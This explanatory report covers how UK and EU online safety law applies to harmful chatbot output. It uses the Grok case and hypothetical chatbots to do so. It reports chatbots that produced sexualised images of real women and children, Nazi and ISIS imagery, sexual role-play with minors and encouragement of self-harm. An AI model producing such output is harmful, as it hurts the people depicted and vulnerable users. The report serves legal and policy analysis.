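# How online safety law regulates harmful output from AI chatbots

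## Harmful chatbot output and the questions a law must answer

Online safety law requires internet companies to protect people from illegal or harmful material on their services. Two large European examples are the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act of 2023 and the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022. Lawmakers wrote both mainly for companies that carry what users post, such as social networks, and for search engines, which index other people's websites.

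A chatbot is a service in which a generative AI model answers a user's messages with text, images, audio or video. The company that offers it to the public is its provider. Some providers sell companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a social relationship with the user. Because chatbots generate their own output, they don't fit easily into laws about posts and web pages, and the first question under each of those laws is whether it covers a given chatbot. California instead passed a statute specifically for companion chatbots, SB 243, in 2025, and Australia's online safety codes include rules for chatbots.

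### The incidents that moved lawmakers

Two of the best-known incidents date from 2024. Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Online Safety Act, raised both in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). In one, an American teenager died after developing a relationship with a chatbot based on a Game of Thrones character. Ofcom listed the death among harms that "involved" generative AI, but did not say that the chatbot caused it.

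The other case concerned a platform where users could build their own chatbots. Some had made "virtual clones" of real people and of dead children. One clone imitated Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 from an act of self-harm after seeing a great deal of suicide and self-harm material online. Another imitated Brianna Ghey, a 16-year-old whom two other teenagers murdered in 2023. In this case, the families had the most reason to be hurt, and they had never talked to the bots.

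The third incident was far larger and much easier to measure. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. X users can ask Grok's public account to alter a picture by replying under anyone's post. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

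In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) studied the start of the same wave for AI Forensics, a European non-profit. On 2 January he collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated, all from 25 December to 1 January, without filtering by content. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. About 95% were replies to a post, and nearly all of those replies came from someone other than the post's author. Bouchaud then used one of Google's Gemini models to label whether each image showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person was in "minimal attire", meaning underwear, a bikini or similar clothing. He checked 100 images by hand and got the same proportions.

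By that measure, 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. "Minimal attire" does not mean naked, and the label does not indicate whether anyone consented. About 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. Most of these were not sexualised, but Bouchaud found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire. Some of Grok's images showed children under five. He also found Nazi symbols and propaganda for the terrorist group ISIS, including pictures of executions.

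Conger and colleagues report two other counts, one by the newspaper itself and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse.

| Who counted | Images examined | Period | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | people in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
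| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, drawn at random | 29 December to 8 January | sexualised images of men, women or children | about 65% |

The percentages are closer than they look. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 43% of all the images showed women in minimal attire, close to the newspaper's figure of at least 41%. The campaign group also counted men and children, and its definition included underwear and swimwear as well as sexual poses. Scaled up to the whole period, the newspaper's share gives at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, and the campaign group's gives just over three million of women, men and children. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain than the others because it is based on a small count.

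X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day) and the following week said it would stop the Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothes. According to an AI Forensics brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), the share of images with people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. But these limits applied only to Grok on X, and Grok's own app and website kept producing sexual images, some much more explicit than anything the X account had posted. By then Ofcom had opened an investigation of X, and the European Commission had ordered the company to preserve its documents about Grok.

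### How many children use chatbots

Lawmakers' worry about children would matter less if few children used these services. In Britain most do. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) announced the results of a survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. The fieldwork took place in August and September 2026, as Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) explains, and the headline figure refers to children who use the internet: 81% of them had used a chatbot in the previous six months. (The trade publication behind Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* attaches the 81% to ages 11 to 17, but the fuller accounts give 8 to 17.)

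Among the children who used chatbots, 35% did so daily and 82% at least weekly; 53% used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. According to a Bengali-language report on the survey by the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24.com (2026), slightly more than a third of the 13- to 17-year-olds had role-played with a chatbot. By comparison, 64% of 2,081 adults surveyed in Great Britain had recently used a chatbot, according to the same report.

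These figures cover use and don't give a rate of harm. The closest figure to one comes from *Talking to machines*, a survey by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. It found that 20% of the children who had used an AI assistant or companion had experienced "potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions" with it. That phrase is broad, so the result does not show that one in five of these children came to harm.

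### Four kinds of output and three legal positions

Regulators worry about four kinds of chatbot output: hateful, violent, sexual, and encouraging suicide or self-harm. Grok's Nazi imagery is an example of hateful output, and its execution scenes are an example of violent output. Sexual output can be text as well as pictures. The Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children, according to The Independent. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) refers to reports of chatbots that encouraged people to hurt or kill themselves.

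The kind of output alone does not determine its legal status. Some output is illegal for everyone because it amounts to a criminal offence, and lawyers call this illegal content. The clearest example is a non-consensual intimate image, which is a real or AI-generated sexual or nude picture of a person, made or shared without that person's consent. Sharing one is a crime in the United Kingdom, as Ofcom (2026) noted when it announced its investigation of X. Other output, usually called "content harmful to children", is lawful for adults, but a service must keep it from children. Pornography is the standard example. Much output on unpleasant subjects is lawful for everyone, such as an accurate account of how the Nazi party came to power.

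Which outputs are illegal depends on the country, and the differences are large for hateful output. Britain makes it an offence to stir up racial hatred. Since 2008, EU law has required member states to punish public incitement to hatred on grounds such as race and religion. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hate speech, with exceptions such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence. Bouchaud points out that France and Germany strictly regulate the distribution of Nazi and ISIS material. The same Grok picture of a Nazi flag could therefore get someone prosecuted in Berlin but be protected speech in Texas. A provider that offers one model worldwide can't rely on a single list of forbidden outputs unless it applies the strictest country's rules everywhere.

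Some output is hard to classify even under one country's law. A photograph altered to show a real woman in a bikini without her consent is humiliating, but it isn't obviously an "intimate" image or pornography. When Ofcom opened its investigation, it said only that the undressed images "may amount to" one or the other. AI Forensics argues that laws built around sexually explicit content are too narrow, and gives the example of an AI edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab.

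Another risk comes from repeated use, and classifying replies one at a time will not catch it. Children of the Digital Age, drawing on an Ofcom discussion paper about AI companions, describes a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Each reply may be harmless on its own, but the child may still come to rely on the chatbot instead of working things out with the friends. Researchers do not yet know how common this is or what it leads to, but a law that defines its duties in terms of individual items of content will have trouble addressing it.

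### Who wrote the reply?

Platform law assumes that users make content and companies carry it. The company's duties therefore concern how it handles other people's content. It must assess the risks, take reports from users, and remove illegal posts once it learns of them. A chatbot's reply does not fit this assumption because nobody posted it; the provider's own model produced it when the user asked.

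Providers hold users, rather than themselves, responsible for what a chatbot produces. xAI's terms, which AI Forensics quote, make users "responsible for" the output, and on 3 January Musk said that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. On this view the chatbot is a tool, like a camera, and the person using it is the author. This view is partly right, because any output depends on the user's prompt as well as on the model. A user who spends an hour tricking a chatbot past its safeguards has surely contributed a good deal to what comes out.

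The Grok case is a poor example for the argument, though. Short, plain requests were enough to produce the results, so xAI could hardly call them unforeseeable. The camera comparison is even weaker for self-harm. If a chatbot encourages a distressed teenager to hurt himself, it makes little sense to say that he wrote the encouragement, when he is its victim.

Web search makes it even harder to tell whose content an answer is. Traditional search engines link to pages that other people wrote. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025) describes how AI search tools now generate answers themselves. When an assistant combines several health websites into one paragraph of advice, the facts may come from the sites, while the wording, selection and any dangerous mistake may come from the model.

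Authorship also affects what a provider can usefully do. A platform can take down a post after a complaint, but by the time anyone complains about a chatbot's reply, the user has read it. The provider therefore has to do much of the work in advance, by choosing training data and adjusting the model, and then run filters during the conversation. AI Forensics concedes that no provider can prevent every harmful reply, since a model's output varies from one run to the next. It proposes that regulators judge whether a provider put safeguards in place and how well those work. That seems the workable standard, but the evidence it requires can be hard to get. Researchers could count Grok's images within days because X displayed them to everyone, whereas a private chat is visible only to the user, who may be a child, and the provider, which holds the logs.

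### Four steps and three example chatbots

To find out how any of these laws applies to a particular chatbot, one can work through four steps in order.

1. Is the chatbot covered? The answer may depend on its features, its size or its purpose. If it is no, that law imposes no duties on the provider, however bad the output.
2. Which outputs count? A law may reach only illegal content, or also content harmful to children, or only certain subjects such as suicide.
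3. What must the provider do, and what must it record? Typical duties are risk assessments, filters, age checks and published procedures.
4. How does a failure come to light, and what does it cost? A regulator may investigate and fine the company, or an injured person may be able to sue.

Small differences in design can change the answer to the first step. Under the British Act, for instance, it matters whether users can come across one another's content, whether the chatbot searches more than one website or database, and whether it can generate pornography. Three imaginary chatbots that differ in these respects make useful test cases.

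- Chatbot A is a companion app. One user talks to one bot, in text only. It does not search the web, and users can't share their conversations in the app or publish characters for others to talk to.
- Chatbot B is a general assistant. People use it for homework, work and everyday questions, and it searches the web before it answers. ChatGPT is a familiar product of this type.
- Chatbot C makes images and is part of a social network. A user asks for a picture in a public thread, and the result appears there as a post that other users can see and share, much as Grok's did on X.

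## The United Kingdom: the Online Safety Act and Ofcom's guidance

The Online Safety Act applies to three kinds of internet service: user-to-user services, search services and publishers of pornography. It has no separate category for chatbots, so it covers a chatbot only if the chatbot is one of these services or part of one. Ofcom explained this test in an open letter in November 2024, in an explainer in December 2025, and again in February 2026, when it explained why it couldn't investigate part of the Grok affair.

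### Which chatbots the Act covers

Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one where users may encounter content that other users generate, upload or share. According to Ofcom's letter, a chatbot meets this definition if people can share its output with other users of the service, or if several people can talk to it in a group chat. Platforms where users build chatbots and publish them for others also qualify, such as the one that hosted the clones of Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The Act treats these chatbots' output like a post that a person typed. Section 55 supports this reading, because a user's content includes anything the user generates with "software or an automated tool".

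A search service lets people search more than one website or database. Ofcom's example is an assistant that answers a health question with live results from advice websites and patient forums.

The rules on pornography reach furthest into private chats. Under section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a service publishes pornography even when an automated tool generates it in response to one user's prompt and nobody else sees it. The same section excludes pornography that consists only of text, with or without emoji, so an app needs age checks if it reads an erotic story aloud to a child but not if it only types the story. Section 61, which lists the material that user-to-user and search services must keep from children, makes the same exception. It belongs to Part 3 of the Act, *Providers of regulated user-to-user services and regulated search services* (2023). Erotic text therefore doesn't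 count under either section, although Ofcom's explainer could suggest otherwise by listing chatbots that "cannot generate pornographic content" among the unregulated ones.

The Act doesn't regulate a chatbot that fits none of the three descriptions, even if its replies are illegal. Even when a chatbot does fit one, the duties on illegal content and on protecting children apply to its output only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results, according to Ofcom's February statement. Those duties don't cover a reply that the chatbot gives one user without a search.

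### The three example chatbots

The Online Safety Act doesn't apply to Chatbot A, the text-only companion app, because its users can't share anything, it doesn't search, and the Act's rules on pornography don't cover text. The chatbot could encourage a 13-year-old to hurt herself without its provider breaching the Act. The Act would apply if the provider made a small change to the product, such as adding a public library of user-made characters, which would make it a user-to-user service, or web search, which would make it a search service.

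Chatbot B, the general assistant, is a search service because it searches the web before it answers. Its provider has duties covering what the search returns, including replies that encourage suicide. If B sometimes answers from the model alone, those duties do not cover those replies, although the user may not notice any difference. None of Ofcom's three statements deals with an answer that mixes search results with the model's own text.

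Chatbot C's pictures appear as public posts, so they are user-generated content and all the user-to-user duties apply. If the provider also offered C as a private app, those duties would not cover pictures made there unless users could share them with one another.

| Output | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal hateful or violent material | no duty | duties if it comes from a search | duties apply |
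| Encouragement of suicide or self-harm | no duty | duties if it comes from a search | duties apply |
| Lawful pornographic text | no pornography duty | no pornography duty | no pornography duty |
| Pornographic images | can't make them | age checks, if it can generate them | must keep them from children |
| Non-consensual intimate images that are not pornographic | can't make them | no duty unless users can share them or a search finds them | duties apply |

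In July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) gave a partial answer to how many real chatbots are like A. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the government's response to a public consultation, states that the Act already covers most of the chatbots that children use most. That is reassuring about the big general assistants, but the Act doesn't necessarily cover every reply from a service it covers.

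### What a covered provider must do

The main duties on user-to-user services come in a natural order, and search services have similar ones for their results.

1. The provider assesses the risk that users will encounter illegal content. If children are likely to use the service, it makes a second assessment of the risks to them. These duties took effect on 16 March and 24 July 2025.
2. It takes proportionate measures against illegal content. It must try to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds, which include child sexual abuse material and intimate image abuse, and must take illegal content down quickly once it knows about it.
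3. It protects children from content that is lawful for adults. Pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders are in the strictest class.
4. Where the service allows such material, it uses "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from it. A service that publishes its own pornography must meet the same standard, keep a written record of its method and publish a summary.
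5. It gives users an easy way to report content and to complain, and acts on what they send.

Ofcom's draft codes of practice, which the 2024 letter summarised, added measures such as a named person who answers for compliance and a well-trained moderation team. The requirements have since grown. In September 2026 Ofcom warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes, and its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules in November. Parliament has also set a 48-hour deadline for removing a reported intimate image, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

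Because the measures only have to be proportionate, a single screenshot of harmful output does not prove a breach. Ofcom has to examine the provider's risk assessment and systems, and it can demand internal documents.

### Fines and court orders

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with £1 billion of such revenue could therefore be fined up to £100 million. Below £180 million of revenue, the maximum stays at £18 million, so it is a larger share of revenue for smaller companies. For a company with £100 million, it is 18%.

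Actual fines can be far lower. In September 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for not answering a request for information.

In the most serious cases of continuing breach, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it. Oliver Griffiths, who runs online safety at Ofcom, explained the limits of these orders in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026). He wrote that Ofcom can't get an order solely because a company hasn't paid its fine, and that collecting money from overseas sites with no British assets can be particularly hard. A small foreign companion app could therefore block British users, ignore the fine and come back later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek orders in both situations.

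### The investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 about the images that Grok was posting and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. X is a user-to-user service, so this is a real example of the chatbot C case. The investigation was to determine whether X had assessed the risks properly, protected users from illegal images, and kept pornography away from children.

Ofcom couldn't do the same for Grok's separate app and website. A picture that Grok made for a user there without searching the web was neither user-generated content nor search content, even if it was illegal. Ofcom said in February that it was "currently unable to investigate" the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. It could only consider whether xAI had published pornography without age checks, and it had not yet decided whether to open a case on that.

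Since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. A person who requested such an image in a private Grok chat could face prosecution, but xAI, whose model generated it, had no duty under the Online Safety Act to prevent it. Data protection law may fill some of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law, began investigating X and xAI in February, and its inquiry covers the safeguards in Grok.

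Ofcom can enforce the pornography rules against some image tools. In November 2025 it fined Itai Tech £50,000 for failing to check users' ages on its "nudification" site, which made fake nude pictures from ordinary photographs. Because the fine concerned only children's access to the site, it did not help the women in the pictures.

By October Ofcom had narrowed the X case to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that some pornography behind X's age gate had remained visible to unverified accounts under specific conditions. This fault was not directly connected to the Grok reports. X fixed it after Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom then set aside the children's duties without making a finding on them, though it may return to them.

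The investigation was still open at that update, nine months after it began. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any final decision or fine. It planned to publish more before the end of the year. Until Ofcom decides, nobody knows how much a provider must do to comply with the Act when its own chatbot makes the illegal posts.

### Parliament's answer in April 2026

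Two Acts that became law on 29 April 2026 gave ministers the power to write new rules but did not themselves put new safety duties on chatbots like A.

Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act. The new section lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit serious offences that the Act lists. An "AI service" is any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of what it does. Ministers could therefore give a chatbot provider the same duties as a social network to assess risks, limit illegal content and handle complaints, and give Ofcom the power to investigate and fine the provider.

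The section also lets ministers amend the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools. They may well need to, because many speech offences depend on what the speaker intended, and it isn't obvious whose intention counts when a model generated the words.

Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 inserted section 214A, which lets ministers require providers of specified internet services to keep out children below a chosen age, to switch off particular features for them, or to limit when and for how long they use the service. The content doesn't have to be illegal, because any "risk of harm" to children is enough.

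Both powers took effect at once. The government must report to Parliament on its progress with section 216A by 31 December 2026 unless it has laid draft regulations under that section before then.

### Whether there is a chatbot offence

Law firms' accounts differ on what else the Crime and Policing Act did. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that it created a crime of developing or offering chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. Osborne Clarke mentions no such crime, and neither does the long section-by-section list in Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026).

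The enacted text supports the second view. Section 248, which covers AI services, creates a power but no offence. The Act's two offences for AI tools concern image generators. The confusion probably comes from an amendment that the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026, which would have created a general chatbot offence punishable by up to five years in prison. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes the amendment and notes that the government preferred regulation. RPC still treated the amendment as a pending proposal in June, six weeks after the Act became law without it.

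The image-generator offences can still apply to a chatbot. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, it is a crime to make or supply a "thing", including a program or a service, for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A thing qualifies if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was for that use. The maximum sentence is three years. A provider has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from making such images without consent.

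The ministers' letter to the opposition, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), presented the clause as a ban on nudification tools. A site that advertises nudification plainly falls within the clause. Chatbot C is a harder case because it can draw anything. Its provider would have a fair argument if a few users got past good filters, but a much weaker one if simple requests kept working for weeks after the company learned of them.

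The other offence covers tools made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images and carries a maximum sentence of five years. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out the offence, which still had no start date in mid-2026.

### What the government has promised

In June 2026 the government said it would bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would have to block children from using features that allow sexually explicit content or sexual role-play. This would change the law for chatbot A, whose erotic text the Act does not currently cover.

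Under the July paper, chatbots would also have to impose regular breaks on users under 18, and experts would advise on their length and frequency. The government also promised action on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, which could go as far as banning children from some services if other rules fail. It repeated its commitment to make all chatbots act on illegal content. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service would be exempt from the new measures, and regulations would define the remaining details.

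DSIT based much of this on its consultation, in which 80% of respondents to the full version saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. People who answer government consultations tend to care about the subject already, so that figure can't be used to measure concern among the whole public. The paper offers little evidence that breaks would reduce emotional dependence, and it leaves their design for later.

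None of these promises appears to bind a chatbot provider yet. The first regulations on children's access cover social media. The culture department's press release of 7 December, *Childhood first* (DCMS, 2026), announced that from May 2027 the minimum age for a social media account will be 16. The News International (2026), in *UK social media ban for under-16s to take effect in May 2027*, reports that ministers were laying the regulations before Parliament on 8 December and that nearly 200 platforms will have to comply. The government expects X to be among them, according to *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026).

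The announced ban concerns social media accounts, so it seems to affect chatbots only indirectly. A 14-year-old who can't hold an account on a social network can't ask chatbot C for a picture there, but the ban appears not to cover standalone services such as A and B. In July 2026 the government planned to introduce its further regulations by July 2027.

### Objections to the new powers

Some observers worry about the breadth of section 216A. Tech Policy Press's *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* noted that ministers could amend any provision of the Online Safety Act. Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. The final text exempts only the section that defines "harm".

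The government defended the power in a *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), arguing that chatbots change quickly, that it hadn't yet gathered the evidence for detailed duties, and that waiting for another suitable bill would take too long. In a second letter, Hanson and Levitt pointed to the Act's "uneven application" to generative AI. The memorandum also stressed that ministers can use the power only against illegal AI content and serious offences, and that Parliament must approve each set of regulations. These limits are real, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations, so MPs who like most of a chatbot rule can't change the part they dislike.

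Winston Taylor warns of "a high degree of uncertainty" for companies, since most of the detail will come later and some of it depends on further reports. A provider designing a companion app today has to check the three old categories, the image-generator offences and two sets of possible regulations, without knowing which chatbots those regulations will cover.

The most serious objection concerns replies that are dangerous but lawful. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that section 216A is limited to illegal conduct, and gives the example of a chatbot that encourages someone to self-harm or commit suicide without the reply amounting to a crime. Section 214A may help if the user is a child, because it lets ministers close a service or feature to children for any risk of harm, but it does not protect adults. If a chatbot's lawful replies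 make a lonely 30-year-old steadily worse over months of conversation, neither power lets ministers require the provider to do anything about them.

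## The European Union: the Digital Services Act

Like the British Act, the Digital Services Act has no category for chatbots. It sorts services by what they do with information and how many people use them. Peers (2026) describes one set of rules for online platforms of any size and a stricter set, enforced by the European Commission, for the biggest platforms and search engines.

### The Act's categories

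The Act regulates intermediary services, which transmit, temporarily copy or store information for other people. Three categories matter for chatbots.

- A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. Cloud storage is a simple example.
- An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public at the user's request, as a social network does.
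- An online search engine lets people search the web.

A platform or search engine becomes "very large" when the Commission designates it. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

A chatbot doesn't fit any of these categories neatly. It stores the user's messages, as a hosting service would, but the user doesn't provide the replies. It usually shows a reply to one person, not the public, and it may or may not search the web before answering. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* quotes João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, who describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something closer to a publisher of its own content, which the Act has no category for.

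### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language, by entering a query on any subject. The query can be a keyword, phrase, voice request or other input, and the results can come "in any format" in which users can find information related to their query. This definition is narrower than the British test, under which a service need only search more than one website or database. A health chatbot that searches five medical sites would be a search service in Britain but probably not a search engine in the EU.

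The case for including chatbots starts with the words "in any format". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't require a list of links, so a paragraph composed from several websites can be a search result. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, add that Google and Bing now put AI-written summaries in their own results, and nobody doubts that they are search engines. The phrase "in principle" allows for the websites that block ChatGPT, and Google doesn't index the whole web either. Lorente and Gardhouse also rely on Recital 119, an explanatory passage in the EU's later AI Act, which states that a chatbot can provide a search engine "to the extent that" it searches all websites and combines the results into one answer.

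The case against treating a chatbot as a search engine is that an intermediary stands between a user and other people's information, while a chatbot writes new text and may add claims that no website contains. The Act's rule for counting a search engine's users also refers to "indexed" information, and a model answering from its training has no index in the ordinary sense. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, which means it answers more than half without a search.

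They argue that even those answers should count, because the model absorbed much of the web in training and draws on it in a way that resembles looking things up in an index. That is a stretch, because a model that finished training last year doesn't let anyone search websites, and on this reasoning nearly every general chatbot would be a search engine. The words "to the extent that" in Recital 119 also suggest a narrower reading, in which a chatbot counts as a search engine only insofar as it searches websites. No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI when Verfassungsblog discussed the question in February 2026.

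### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. In its press release, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to Search Engine Journal, that figure was for ChatGPT search over the six months to March 2026.

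The extra duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as "by January 2027", while some press accounts give it as the end of December.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission named the whole product, but the user figure and the legal reasoning are both based on its search function. Under a narrow reading, according to The Next Web, which cites Politico's reporting, the Act would probably cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but might not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, fears that its strictest duties will not cover emotional dependence and manipulative design, which arise mainly in conversation.

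Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer a broader reading. Article 34 requires a designated provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they argue that the chat function could be one of those systems. Their reading makes practical sense, since OpenAI would struggle to assess how ChatGPT answers distressed teenagers after a web search while ignoring how it answers them without one. But the European Commission hasn't endorsed it. According to its list of designated services, updated on 6 November, the Commission had not yet published the designation decision, so outsiders could not check the decision's exact scope.

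### The three example chatbots

Chatbot A, the companion app, is not an online platform, because only the user sees its replies. It is not a search engine either, unless one accepts that a model's training amounts to an index. Lorente and Gardhouse would probably call it a hosting service, since it stores the user's messages and needs them to continue the conversation. Even if they are right, a hosting service's duties concern what users store, so the Act would still do little about A's replies. The same gap exists in Britain, and in the EU it would remain even if A had 50 million European users.

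Chatbot B, the general assistant, counts as a search engine under the Commission's reasoning, at least when it searches the web. If it has fewer than 45 million users, it has only general duties, such as providing clear terms of use and publishing its user numbers. Above that threshold, the Commission can designate it as a very large online search engine. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises providers of other assistants with web search to prepare for this. B could also become partly an online platform if it let users publish their own versions of the chatbot. ChatGPT already offers this through custom GPTs, and Lorente and Gardhouse argue that the feature meets the definition of an online platform.

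Chatbot C is part of a social network, which is an online platform, so the network's duties cover the risks C creates. Before the ChatGPT decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion "would have been different" for a chatbot built into social media, as Grok is. If the provider also offers C as a separate app, it is unsettled whether that app is a "related system" of the network or must meet a definition by itself.

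### What a designated provider must do

A designated provider has four main duties.

1. It assesses systemic risks at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, minors and users' physical and mental wellbeing. It must also make an assessment before it launches a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
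2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Article 35 suggests changes to a service's design, tests of its algorithms, age verification and parental controls, among other things.
3. It pays for an independent audit every year.
4. It gives data to researchers whom the authorities have vetted, so that they can study systemic risks and whether the provider's measures work. Other researchers can get data that is already public on the service.

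The assessment before launch could be demanding for an AI company. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that model updates and new features change AI products quickly, and that there is little guidance on how to assess them. A provider has to decide whether each new model changes the product enough to need its own assessment.

Chats are private, so public data from ChatGPT's interface will reveal little about what it tells teenagers. Researchers will need vetted access to data, which has started slowly. According to PPC Land (2026), Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and the applicants withdrew six.

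### Hateful replies and violent ones

The Digital Services Act relies on other laws to determine what content is illegal. Under Article 3(h), content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of a member state, as long as the national law is compatible with EU law. A picture glorifying the Nazis can therefore be illegal in Germany and lawful in another member state.

The EU's rule on incitement to hatred covers only public incitement. If chatbot C posts a call for violence against Muslims in a public thread, the post is very likely illegal across the EU. Anyone can report it, and the network must deal with the report. If chatbot A writes the same sentence to one user in private, it may not count as public incitement, in which case the Act's rules on illegal content would not apply.

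The Act does not require any provider to remove a graphic but lawful story about a murder, although a provider may forbid such stories in its terms of use. A designated service must still consider whether violent replies harm children or users' mental health, and reduce that risk if they do. The provider of a small chatbot with no public posts has no duties under the Act regarding such a story.

### Which duties protect minors

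Article 28 contains the Act's most direct rules for children, and it applies only to online platforms. A platform open to minors must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. It must not show users advertising based on profiling when it is reasonably certain that they are minors. Article 25, which bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, also covers only platforms. Small companies are exempt from both articles unless their platform is very large.

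The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the advertising ban doesn't follow from that designation, although PPC Land lists it among the rules that now matter for ChatGPT. OpenAI must instead address risks to children in its systemic risk assessment. This lets it choose its measures more freely, which leaves parents with less of a fixed rule to cite.

| Duty | Chatbot A | Chatbot B, not designated | Chatbot B, designated | Chatbot C on a very large network |
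|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on reports of illegal replies | no | unsettled | unsettled | yes |
| Keep minors safe under Article 28 | no | no | no | yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | no | no | yes, at least for search | yes |
| Pay for a yearly audit | no | no | yes | yes |

The two unsettled entries depend on whether a search engine is a type of hosting service, because the duty to handle reports applies only to hosting services. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services, but the Act's text doesn't settle the question and scholars disagree.

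### Liability for a reply the model wrote

Article 6 protects a hosting service from liability for illegal information that its users store, as long as the service doesn't know about the information or removes it quickly after finding out. A chatbot provider would like the same protection for its model's replies.

A chatbot company probably can't use the Act's hosting exemption for its model's replies. The exemption covers information "provided by" a user, and the user provides the prompt but the model produces the reply. Lorente and Gardhouse, who otherwise read the Act broadly, accept that model outputs don't meet the hosting definition. They also report an argument by Hacker and colleagues, based on a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Under that judgment, a company can lose the exemption if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting users' content. Hacker and colleagues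 argue that a company whose model writes the content is even less neutral.

The exemption could still protect a chatbot provider for content that users themselves supplied, such as an uploaded photograph or the instructions for a custom chatbot. Chatbot C is the hardest case, because its picture appears in a thread at a user's request and looks like any other post. The company that runs the network could argue that it only hosts what the user ordered, but that argument seems weak when the company itself made the picture. No court appears to have decided the question.

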